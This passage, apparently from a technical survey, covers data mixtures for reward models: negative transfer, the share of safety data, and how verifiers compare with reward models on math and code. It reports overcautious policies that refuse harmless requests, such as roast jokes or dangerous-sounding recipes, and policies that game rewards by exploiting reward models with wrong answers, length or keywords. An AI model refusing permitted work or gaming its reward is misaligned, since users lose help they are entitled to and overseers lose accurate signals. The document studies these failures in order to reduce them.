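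The datasets had other problems besides wrong labels. When Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture from them using only this filter, the Llama policy averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 for the unfiltered Tulu 3 mixture alone. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 13.8, compared with 22.7. Their full recipe also selected for clear, well-specified prompts and restored kinds of task that the filters had cut too heavily. With the resulting mixture, the policy averaged 56.0 using 30 percent fewer pairs than the Tulu 3 mixture. The final step added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, which raised the average from 55.4 to 56.0 even though they were held to a lower standard for prompt quality.

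Training on Code-Preference-Pairs alone had the clearest side effects. It raised the Llama policy's score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Dropping the conflicting pairs raised the ARC-Challenge score only to 45.5, so wrong labels can't explain much of the loss. The Qwen policy trained on the same pairs lost nothing on ARC-Challenge, so the harm depended on the base model as well as the source. As with the Tulu 2.5 results, these side effects were seen under DPO and may not carry over to reward models.

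### Holding the number of pairs fixed

Most of these comparisons change the amount of data along with its composition. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) kept the amount fixed by training Llama 3.1 8B reward models on 10,000 pairs each. They drew the pairs from HelpSteer2 and their own dataset, PsyCoPref, which contains replies to people describing personal problems. Language models wrote the replies, and GPT-4o rated them on principles such as empathy and support for the client's autonomy.

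| Training pairs | Counseling accuracy | RewardBench accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 counseling | 96.3 | 74.5 | 85.4 |
| 5,000 of each | 95.8 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| 10,000 HelpSteer2 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 87.1 |

Replacing half of the counseling pairs with HelpSteer2 pairs lowered the counseling score by 0.5 points and raised the RewardBench score by 15.1. Replacing half of the HelpSteer2 pairs with counseling pairs raised the counseling score by 10.3 points and the RewardBench score by 0.8. Half of each source gave nearly all of its benefit, and the results show no sign of conflict between the two.

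The 0.8-point gain is too small to rely on. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues report 86.6 on RewardBench for an 8B model trained only on HelpSteer2, 2.2 points below the figure in the table. Chance or small differences in setup can evidently move the score by more than 0.8 points. They also report only one run for each mixture and don't break the RewardBench scores down by category.

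Keeping the total number of training pairs fixed tests whether one source can replace part of another, but a developer who adds a source normally keeps all the old pairs. If the mixed model had done worse on RewardBench, the cause could have been the 5,000 missing HelpSteer2 pairs rather than the counseling pairs. A fourth model trained on only 5,000 HelpSteer2 pairs would separate these explanations. If the mixed model scored below this fourth model, the counseling pairs did harm. If it scored between the fourth model and the one trained on 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, the counseling pairs improve RewardBench performance, but by less than additional HelpSteer2 pairs would.

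The same study contains a hint of negative transfer in the Skywork data. The 8B models trained only on HelpSteer2 ranked 81.7 and 85.5 percent of the counseling pairs correctly in the two experiments. The Skywork reward model, built on the same Llama model, was trained on 7,221 HelpSteer2 pairs and about 70,000 others, but ranked only 57.9 percent correctly. Llama itself, with no reward model training, got 80.1 percent when Zhang and colleagues prompted it to choose the better reply. The training settings differed, so the added sources may not explain the whole gap. The Skywork model scores 93.1 on RewardBench, so a developer using only that benchmark would have missed its weakness on counseling pairs.

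### More sources usually help

Another way to measure a source's effect is to remove it from a finished mixture. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Think Twice* for a generative reward model trained on HelpSteer3, the Skywork selection, Code-Preference-Pairs and Math-Step-DPO, which has about 10,000 pairs of math solutions. Removing HelpSteer3 lowered the model's score by 4.4 points on RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, and by 1.5 points on RM-Bench. Removing Math-Step-DPO lowered the scores by 2.1 and 0.9 points. They trained their main models for a fixed 400 steps. If they also did so for the ablations, the remaining sources made up more of the training, and the lower scores don't come from a shorter run.

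Math-Step-DPO looks much worse on its own, with the sixth-lowest average (60.2) of the 39 datasets compared in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. OffsetBias scored even lower, at 57.9, although it is part of the successful Skywork selection. A source's score when used alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to a mixture.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also trained a model on all the open datasets combined. It averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, while the model trained on the best single dataset, a preference mix made for OLMo 2, averaged 69.4. The paper concludes that simply accumulating preference pairs doesn't improve reward models. However, the combined model's deficit comes from RewardBench, where it scored 79.5 and the model trained on the OLMo 2 mix scored 84.2. Over the other six benchmarks, the combined model is slightly ahead, at 67.1 to 66.9. The overall half-point gap is also within the noise,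 since models trained on three similar subsets of the paper's own data differed by up to 0.6 points.

The combined model beat 36 of the 39 single-dataset models, and the two that beat it had trained on datasets that were already mixtures. So pooling all the sources is a reasonable default for a developer who knows nothing about them, though careful selection can do better.

Smaller studies also favor adding data. *Libra* (2025) kept its training sets comparable in size by repeating examples, and found that adding ordinary question-answering data improved a generative reward model. Reasoning data raised accuracy from 76.2 to 77.1 on the paper's reasoning benchmark, and general data raised it from 89.3 to 90.7 on RewardBench. *Cheems* (2025), on Chinese reward models, reports that neither its human-labeled pairs nor its GPT-4o-labeled pairs were sufficient alone.

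### How to establish negative transfer

A convincing test needs at least three training sets: the existing mixture, the mixture plus the new source, and the mixture plus an equal number of fresh pairs of the kinds it already contains. Comparing the first two shows whether the reward model gets worse when the new source is added. The third set matches the second in size and training length, so it shows whether longer training, rather than the new source, caused the decline.

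Comparing training sets requires several runs on each with different random seeds, and a test with enough questions. In the math category of RewardBench 2, if two models each get about 60 percent right and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 5 points. That is larger than the drop in the math score after Ai2 added Skywork pairs to the Tulu 3 mixture. More seeds would reduce the noise from training, but reducing the noise from the test would require more questions.

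Average scores can hide the harm done by adding a source, so developers should compare results by category. They should also include tests from outside the usual benchmarks if the policy will be used in a specialized field such as counseling.

A fall in benchmark accuracy matters most if the policy also gets worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained policies against several reward models, including an older 8B Skywork model and a new 4B model with almost equal RewardBench scores (93.1 and 93.4). A Llama policy that started at 33.2 on a set of chat benchmarks fell to 31.6 with the older reward model and rose to 38.2 with the new one. A Qwen policy that started at 40.0 improved with both, to 45.9 with the older model and 50.2 with the new one. The check should therefore use the policy that the reward model will train. If that policy also gets worse, the tests for the four causes can show whether to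 correct the labels, balance the pairs, train for longer or collect new answers.

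## How much safety data should the mixture contain?

No single share of safety data has worked across model sizes and benchmarks. Small reward models are sensitive to the balance between safety and helpfulness data, but large ones are much less so, provided the mixture contains some of each. In recent experiments on policy models, the kind of safety data often mattered more than the amount, especially whether it included harmless requests that sound dangerous.

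### Why safety is so sensitive to weights

A refusal can be right for one request and wrong for a similar one, as the earlier bomb and cake prompts showed. Raising the scores of all refusals makes a reward model less likely to rank harmful answers highest but more likely to rank needless refusals highest.

Suppose a reward model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that contain alarming words, so it can only learn one bonus for refusing any of them. As in the earlier answer-length example, the best bonus is the logit of the share of pairs that the refusal wins. With nine harmful requests for every harmless one, the bonus is 2.2 points. Doubling the weight of all these pairs leaves it at 2.2, while doubling the weight of only the harmful ones raises it to 2.9. With equal numbers of each, the bonus is zero. The ratio of harmful to harmless requests in the safety data can matter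 as much as the total amount.

RewardBench combines both errors in one Safety score. Adding data sources greatly raised this score for the 13B Tulu 2.5 reward model, but the increase doesn't show which error became rarer.

### Anthropic's experiments on the balance

The most direct experiments on reward models are among the oldest. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the comparisons that became HH-RLHF for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which the reward model learned to score lower.

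The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons. They varied the share of harmlessness data from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other kind. For example, a model trained only to prefer helpful answers will tend to prefer the answer that helps with a bank robbery.

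Between these extremes, the large models' accuracy changed little with the share, while the small models' accuracy peaked more distinctly near the middle. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones. This fits the earlier argument that weights matter less for a model that can distinguish domains.

Because the total number of pairs was fixed, raising the share of helpfulness or harmlessness pairs also removed pairs of the other kind. A second experiment avoided this by keeping all the data and multiplying the harmlessness loss by a factor λ of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model and 1.5 percent in the largest.

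Average accuracy on the two tests was higher at λ = 2 or 3 than at λ = 1. The dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so if λ multiplies the loss on each harmlessness pair, harmlessness data had 31 percent of the total weight at λ = 1, 48 percent at λ = 2, and 58 percent at λ = 3. But an average that counts both tests equally favors a roughly even mixture, and a developer whose users rarely make harmful requests might prefer a different balance.

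The conflict seems to be specific to safety. Large reward models trained on the same data mixed with comparisons between summaries did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

### When the policy becomes too cautious

A reward model that ranks both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs well can still produce an overcautious policy. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that such a policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were ordinary. They concluded that training had optimized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little.

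"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" attributes its models' excessive refusals to the way the data was collected. A plain refusal is easy to learn and earns a high score on a harmful request. Because crowdworkers continued each conversation with the more harmful answer, the later turns contained few thoughtful replies, such as explaining the problem and trying to change the user's mind. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't have supplied them. The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, without changing the reward model's data mixture.

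### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta avoided choosing one balance by training two reward models. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a single model would have to learn both which answer is better and which prompts are adversarial, and separate models make the task easier.

The safety model's mixture was 90 percent safety data, from Meta and from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and 10 percent helpfulness data. The team reports that the helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness pairs and, apparently, an equal amount of other data sampled from Meta's safety pairs and open datasets. The team chose both mixtures after extensive experiments, but the paper gives no results for the alternatives.

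| Test set | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Helpfulness | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Meta Helpfulness, "significantly better" pairs | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Meta Safety | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Meta Safety, "significantly better" pairs | 89.9 | 94.3 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 72.0 | 55.4 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 71.0 | 74.7 |

Each model did better on its own domain, but the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on Meta's safety test, while the safety model was 7 points behind on the helpfulness test. The safety model still scored above chance on helpfulness, unlike Anthropic's models trained on harmlessness data alone, so even a 10 percent share of helpfulness data may prevent the worst failures.

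During PPO, Meta based the reward for each response on one of the two scores, which ran from 0 to 1. The team tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe answers. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then applied the logit function to the chosen score and rescaled the result.

One of the paper's examples explains how Ponzi schemes work and how people set them up. It scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, so under the rule it would get 0.98 on an untagged prompt and 0.21 on a tagged one. Another example, a refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run, scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, so it would do well only on a tagged prompt. Tagging too many harmless prompts would therefore reward needless refusals, whatever mixtures the two models had trained on.

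The 0.15 threshold catches only some of the harmful answers to untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test, 89 percent of the answers that scored below it were unsafe, but 45 percent of all unsafe answers scored above it.

A fixed threshold also needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. Meta added a second loss term that trained the safety model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The added term raised accuracy on pairs only from 63.7 to 64.5 percent, but it raised the share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5 from 73.0 to 90.4 percent.

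### Pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers

Only 18 percent of Meta's safety pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. In 47 percent both answers were safe, and in 35 percent both were unsafe. The final safety model ranked 94.3 percent of the safe-unsafe pairs correctly, but only 56.9 percent of the pairs with two safe answers and 59.9 percent of those with two unsafe answers.

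Pairs that are hard to predict keep a high effective weight. If these accuracies reflect how consistent the labels are, the model gives the rejected answer an average probability of about 0.11 in the mixed pairs and nearly 0.5 in the others. If ∇m were equally large for all pairs, the mixed pairs would supply only about 5 percent of the gradient late in training, although they make up 18 percent of the safety data. Their true share is probably higher, because a refusal and a compliant reply have very different representations.

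Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a 7B safety reward model partly on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has over 300,000 pairs of answers. They kept only the 51,166 pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. In preliminary experiments, including pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers lowered the model's performance on their own test set. They looked through these pairs and found little difference in safety between the answers. They report no figures for the drop in performance, so its size is unknown.

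Meta kept such pairs and added helpfulness data to rank the safe ones better. Zhang and colleagues used their reward model to detect when a chatbot under attack gave an unsafe answer, so telling two safe answers apart had little value. Meta was training a chat model that would eventually give mostly safe answers, so its reward model had to identify the better ones. A pair of safe answers helps with this if its label records which is more helpful, but the label is mostly noise if annotators had to pick the safer of two equally safe answers.

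### Measuring both errors

More recent experiments have varied the amount or kind of safety data and measured both harmful answers and needless refusals. The ones described below all trained policies, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned six policies on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, answers to adversarial prompts became much safer, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Even with all the safety data, the policy needlessly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. It refused far more often on 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and this rate rose with the amount of safety data.

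Small changes in the share of safety data could visibly change the policy's responses. When asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the policy with about 1 percent safety data wrote them and added a disclaimer. At about 3 percent, it first refused and then offered milder jokes, and at about 5 percent it wrote none.

Adding safety data that contains only harmful requests is especially likely to cause needless refusals. Zhang and colleagues added 3,808 safety pairs to about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a policy with DPO. In each added pair, the rejected answer was an unsafe reply to a red-teaming question. The policy became much safer, but it needlessly refused 16.0 percent of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, up from 2.8 percent.

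Adding harmless examples to the training data can prevent much of the needless refusal that safety data causes. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models fine-tuned without harmless examples gave harmful answers to only 1.3 to 2.0 percent of attacks but refused up to 54.7 percent of harmless requests. Models fine-tuned with them refused far fewer harmless requests but gave harmful answers to between 4.0 and 7.3 percent of attacks.

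*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, reports a similar pattern. When the developers added many more refusals but no general data, general data fell from 49 to 10.6 percent of the mixture and needless refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who asked how to help a friend in crisis until the developers added examples of such requests. They also tested general shares from 10 to 60 percent, but one run per share and at most 34 test prompts per measure are too little data to identify the best share.

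The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless prompts built around phrases that tend to set off refusals gave a better overall balance between safety and needless refusals than about 22,000 general instructions. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), adding harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording to refusal-only training reduced both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Adding general compliance data as well reduced needless refusals further but increased unsafe answers. These results fit the earlier calculation, because only harmless requests that resemble harmful ones correct a misplaced bonus for refusals.

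The content of the safe answers matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that policies trained only on the reasons for refusing made fewer needless refusals than policies trained on refusal statements. This held for safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

More safety data doesn't guarantee a safer policy. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three 7B and 8B models on GSM8K. In some cases, adding safety data made attacks more successful. The paper suggests that noisy examples, or examples covering too few kinds of risk, may be responsible. Safer models also usually refused more harmless requests.

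### Building both errors into the pairs

A reward model can learn about both errors directly, because each pair has a rejected answer. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia built pairs in which the rejected answer was an unsafe reply if the prompt was harmful and a needless refusal if it was safe. Skywork's pairs from WildGuardMix follow the same principle. But Nvidia produced the refusals with prompt templates, so a reward model might learn to recognize those refusals and still miss subtler overcaution, such as an answer with too many warnings.

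Another approach sets the balance separately for each prompt. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, trained reward models for systems that handle images and text. GPT-4o scored each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness and judged how much each score should count for that prompt. A reward model trained jointly on the separate scores and their weighted total ranked 96.3 percent of test pairs correctly by the total, compared with 79.1 percent for one trained on a single score. The test labels came from the same GPT-4o process as the training labels, so the result shows that a reward model can learn prompt-dependent weights but not that GPT-4o chose the right ones.

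### Does any ratio carry over?

Experiments with about 5 percent safety data have had different results. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that fine-tuning data with about 5 percent refusal examples was often enough for a model to answer about 95 percent of toxic prompts safely. Zhang and colleagues used a DPO mixture with 5.8 percent safety data, which raised needless refusals to nearly six times their previous number.

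The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which safety tasks made up a fixed 5 percent of the mixture and included both harmful and harmless requests. A judge scored both kinds, but the policy's compliance with harmless requests still fell by 10.5 percent relative to the model before this stage, while its refusal of harmful ones improved by 8.3 percent. A later training stage reversed most of the drop in compliance and about half of the improvement in refusal. With the same safety training, a more capable model answered permissible requests much better but was worse at refusing harmful ones, so a balance found on a small policy may be wrong for a larger one.

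Bai and colleagues' results suggest that large reward models are less sensitive to the share of safety data, but their helpfulness test used ordinary requests for help, so it did little to measure how the models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer choosing a safety share should test those requests separately from harmful ones, using a reward model of the intended size. If the reward model favors needless refusals, adding pairs in which such a refusal is the rejected response is a better first step than reducing all the safety data, which could also weaken the model's ability to recognize harmful answers.

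## Do math and code comparisons belong in the mixture when answers can be checked automatically?

A program can check many math and code answers, so developers can train a policy on these tasks without a reward model. Math and code pairs are still worth including if the reward model will score such answers. Checkers need reference answers or tests, which most prompts lack, and they reject some correct answers. In recent experiments, the best results came from using a checker and a reward model together, either by labeling the reward model's pairs with the checker or by using the reward model to rank answers that the checker had already sorted.

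### Rewards from a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model's score with the verdict of a program, called a verifier. In the Tulu 3 version, PPO trains the policy to maximize the average of

v(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where v(x, y) is α if answer y to prompt x is correct and 0 if it isn't. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. Lambert and colleagues used α = 10 without tuning it, and β = 0.05 for their final 8B model. If the KL term comes to 20 for some answer, the penalty is 1, so the answer earns 9 points if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

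Tulu 3 used reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The 8B model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 and its MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7. The 70B model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5.

On GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues also compared the verifier's reward alone with the verifier's reward plus a reward model's score, at six values of β. The verifier's reward alone worked better, and adding the scores made the results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks.

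This is weak evidence against math pairs, though. The general reward model in these experiments was trained on UltraFeedback, which isn't a math dataset. The team also added the reward model's scores directly to the verifier's 0 or 10, although reward model scores have no fixed scale across prompts. A reward model trained on good math pairs, or a better way of combining the two signals, might have done better.

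The reward model did help as a starting point for PPO's value model, the network that estimates the baseline for each prompt. Starting this network from the general reward model gave a higher GSM8K score and overall average than starting it from the DPO policy. For the final runs, the team started it from a reward model trained on the Tulu 3 preference mix. The mixture can therefore affect the policy even when a verifier supplies every reward. Methods such as GRPO have no value model, so they do not get this benefit.

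### The case for leaving the pairs out

If a verifier supplies the reward on math and code prompts, the reward model never scores those answers during reinforcement learning. Its math and code pairs then take up training that could go to chat or safety pairs. For example, math pairs make up 36 percent of the 2024 Skywork selection, and dropping them would raise the share of every other source by more than half.

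General reward models have also been poor substitutes for tests. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Qwen3 policy with GRPO on 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. The policy's average score on four code benchmarks rose from 25.0 to 37.0 when the tests provided the reward, but only to 29.3 when the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model did. When they added 20,000 more problems, training against the Skywork model collapsed, and answers rapidly grew longer.

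Math pairs can also fail to help on math tasks, where they should help most. The 6,949 math pairs in the Tulu 2.5 mix brought no visible gain on GSM8K, and Tulu 3's synthetic math and code pairs didn't improve policies trained with DPO.

It is less clear how much math and code comparisons harm a reward model's performance in other domains by taking up room in the mixture, because a model that can distinguish math from chat may learn one without getting worse at the other. The harm is greatest when the developer has fixed the total amount of training.

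### Where verifiers fall short

A verifier needs a reference answer or tests to check against, but proofs and requests for explanations have no final answer to match, and most programming questions come without tests. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that tests also require self-contained code that runs, while most real code depends on other files and libraries. Best-of-N selection also lacks a reference answer, even for simple tasks, because a user who asks a math question doesn't supply the answer.

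A verifier can reject correct answers because of their form, even when it has a reference answer. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) collected 750 answers from three language models to 250 math problems. They compared three rule-based checkers, a language model trained to verify answers, and AceMath-7B-RM, a math reward model whose score had to reach a threshold for an answer to count as correct.

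| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Rule: math_verify in the verl toolkit | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Rule: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Language model: general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
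| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

The strictest rule rejected correct answers over small differences in punctuation or over whether the answer was in a box. Other rules rejected answers that listed the right elements in a different order. At a low threshold, the reward model accepted far more of the correct answers, but also nearly half of the wrong ones. No threshold made it as accurate as the best rule.

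These problems were unusually hard to check. Half came from sets chosen because their complex answer formats often cause false rejections, and the other half were problems that an 8B model almost never solved. Error rates on ordinary math are probably much lower but not negligible. When the Tulu 3 team looked for MATH answers in three formats instead of one, some models' reported scores rose by up to 10 points.

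False rejections can also harm training. Tao and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3 policy on 2,000 problems where generated solutions had failed the rule-based check. With that check as the only reward, the policy's average on four easily checked math benchmarks fell from 48.2 to 47.4. Some of these problems may instead have been too hard for the policy, which would have a similar effect. If a verifier rejects every answer in a group, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, whether the answers are wrong or are correct but written in an unusual form.

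### Combining a verifier with a reward model

Tao and colleagues propose HERO, a hybrid reward in which the verifier sorts answers into accepted and rejected groups and the reward model ranks the answers within each group. Rejected answers get rewards from −α to α, and accepted ones from 1 − β to 1 + β, where α and β are small constants chosen by the developer. The answers with the highest and lowest reward model scores in each group get the top and bottom values of that group's range.

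Suppose α and β are both 0.05, the values HERO uses for easily checked problems. Two accepted answers have reward model scores of 6 and 2, and two rejected answers have scores of 5 and −1. HERO rescales the accepted answers' scores to 1.05 and 0.95, and the rejected answers' scores to 0.05 and −0.05. The rejected answer that scored 5 stays well below the accepted answer that scored 2, because a high reward model score can't lift a rejected answer above an accepted one. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

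The table compares HERO with its two components. Each policy started from the same 4B model and was trained on 2,000 problems. The easy column averages scores on the four easily checked benchmarks, and the hard column averages scores on two benchmarks where GPT-4o compared the policy's answer with the reference. The starting model scored 48.2 in the easy column and 47.1 in the hard column.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy | Hard |
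|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in all three settings. The paper reports identical scores on all four easy benchmarks for two of the reward model runs, so one of those rows may be a mistake. An 8B policy from another model family also improved more with HERO than with either of HERO's components alone, by 2.0 points on the easy benchmarks and 2.3 on the hard ones when trained on easily checked problems.

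A plain weighted sum of the two rewards did much worse than HERO. With three different weights, it scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easy benchmarks, compared with 58.3 for the verifier alone. In Tulu 3, adding reward model scores to the verifier's reward didn't help either. How the two signals are combined seems to matter more than the reward model's size, since replacing HERO's 7B reward model with a 72B one raised the easy average only from 62.0 to 62.8.

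Most of HERO's benefit on the easy benchmarks came from ranking the rejected answers. Ranking only those gave an average of 61.4. This is plausible because the rejected group includes correct answers that the verifier missed, and many hard prompts have no accepted answers. On those prompts the reward model provides the only signal, so its training on math matters.

The reward model was much less safe on its own. When Tao and colleagues used it as the only reward on hard-to-verify problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to nearly zero by step 150, because the policy had found incorrect answers that scored well. On easily checked problems, accuracy settled at about 80 percent.

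AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model specialized for math. HERO therefore provides a good reason to collect math pairs, but it doesn't show that they belong in the same mixture as chat and safety pairs.

### Labeling pairs with tests

A verifier can also produce training pairs for a reward model. The developer samples several answers to a problem, runs the verifier on each, and pairs answers that pass with answers that fail. A reward model trained on these pairs can then score new answers without a reference answer or tests.

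Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built about 307,000 pairs this way in *ACECODER*. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite programming questions from existing datasets and invent about 20 tests for each. Many tests were wrong, so they had a stronger coding model solve each question and discarded every test that its solution failed. They then sampled 16 programs per question and paired two programs if the better one passed more than 80 percent of the tests, the worse one passed at least one, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points.

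With 20 tests, a program that passes 17 can be paired with one that passes 8, but not with one that passes 10. Zeng and colleagues left out programs that passed no tests because a missing package or a small syntax error often caused the failure. The preferred program can still fail some tests, so a "correct" label here means that it is much closer to correct than the program it is paired with.

They used the resulting 7B reward model, AceCodeRM, to choose among 16 programs written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its picks averaged 47.7 on nine code tests, compared with 41.1 for an 8B Skywork reward model and 40.9 for the policy's single most likely answer. Most of this advantage depended on AceCodeRM's base model, a Qwen model specialized for code. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.6, about the same as the Skywork model, which has the same base. As with math in the RewardBench 2 experiments,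 changing the base model had a larger effect than changing the pairs.

The quality of the tests mattered too. Without the filtering step, the average for the Llama policy's answers fell from 47.7 to 45.2.

Zeng and colleagues also trained each of three policies twice by reinforcement learning, once with AceCodeRM as the reward and once with the tests used to label its training pairs.

| Starting policy | Before training | Reward model | Tests |
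|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The tests did clearly better on the base model, which had no chat training. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this policy learned to exploit the reward model. The other two comparisons each show a gap of 0.6 points, in opposite directions, which is too small to pick a winner from single runs.

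A year later, Zhu and colleagues got better results from a reward model than from tests. They further trained the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model on 52,574 pairs of answers that a policy produced during reinforcement learning. The preferred program in each pair had to pass every test. They also added pairs, equal to about 30 percent of the data, in which the rejected program solved a different problem. These taught the model to give lower scores to code that doesn't address the question. During policy training, any answer whose code couldn't be parsed got a reward of zero.

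With this reward model, called CodeScaler, the 8B policy averaged 38.6, compared with 37.0 with the tests and 33.2 with AceCodeRM. A 14B policy reached 43.4 with CodeScaler and 39.1 with the tests. The new pairs probably account for most of the improvement over the original Skywork model. When Zhu and colleagues handled unparseable code the same way with that model, the 8B policy's average rose from 29.3 to about 32.0, 6.6 points below its average with CodeScaler.

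CodeScaler was trained on test results but can beat the tests, which Zhu and colleagues credit to its finer-grained scores. These scores still separate answers when all pass or all fail. CodeScaler also benefited because its pairs came from the same 24,000 problems that the policies trained on. On two sets of synthetic problems, it beat the tests by 1.7 and 0.6 points with the 8B policy, but those leads are less impressive than they look because the tests for synthetic problems are less reliable.

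The reward model can also score solutions to problems that have no tests. When Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 generated problems without tests, the 8B policy's average rose from 38.6 to 39.6. In best-of-8 sampling, CodeScaler chose solutions about as well as a method that writes and runs new tests for every problem, and took a tenth of the time.

### Correctness or its surface marks?

Tests label a pair of programs only by whether each one passes, but the programs usually differ in other ways too. If correct programs tend to be longer or to use more advanced algorithms, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length or certain keywords.

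CodeScaler partly does this. Zhu and colleagues found that the wrong programs it ranked first were 28 percent longer than the correct programs it ranked first, and contained 37 percent more keywords associated with algorithms. The correct programs it ranked last were about half as long as the wrong ones it ranked last.

In one example, the task was to count the swaps needed to move all black balls to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a wrong program of 661 characters, which moved the black balls to the left, scored 7.53.

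Paul and colleagues tested CodeScaler independently, along with the Skywork model it started from. Their benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages and covers five aspects of code quality. They also used a set of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks that fool automated judges.

| Accuracy on | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | CodeScaler, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 87.3 | 87.4 |
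| Speed | 64.6 | 61.3 |
| Memory use | 71.6 | 72.3 |
| Readability | 75.1 | 73.5 |
| Security | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| Altered programs, Python | 57.7 | 75.4 |

The additional code pairs hardly changed accuracy on correctness and slightly lowered it on speed, readability and security, but they made the model much harder to fool. A model that had learned only surface features should have done badly on the altered programs, so this one evidently learned something from the pairs about whether code works. Its robustness also helps explain why CodeScaler was a better reward for reinforcement learning than you would expect from its nearly unchanged correctness score, since a policy in training will exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

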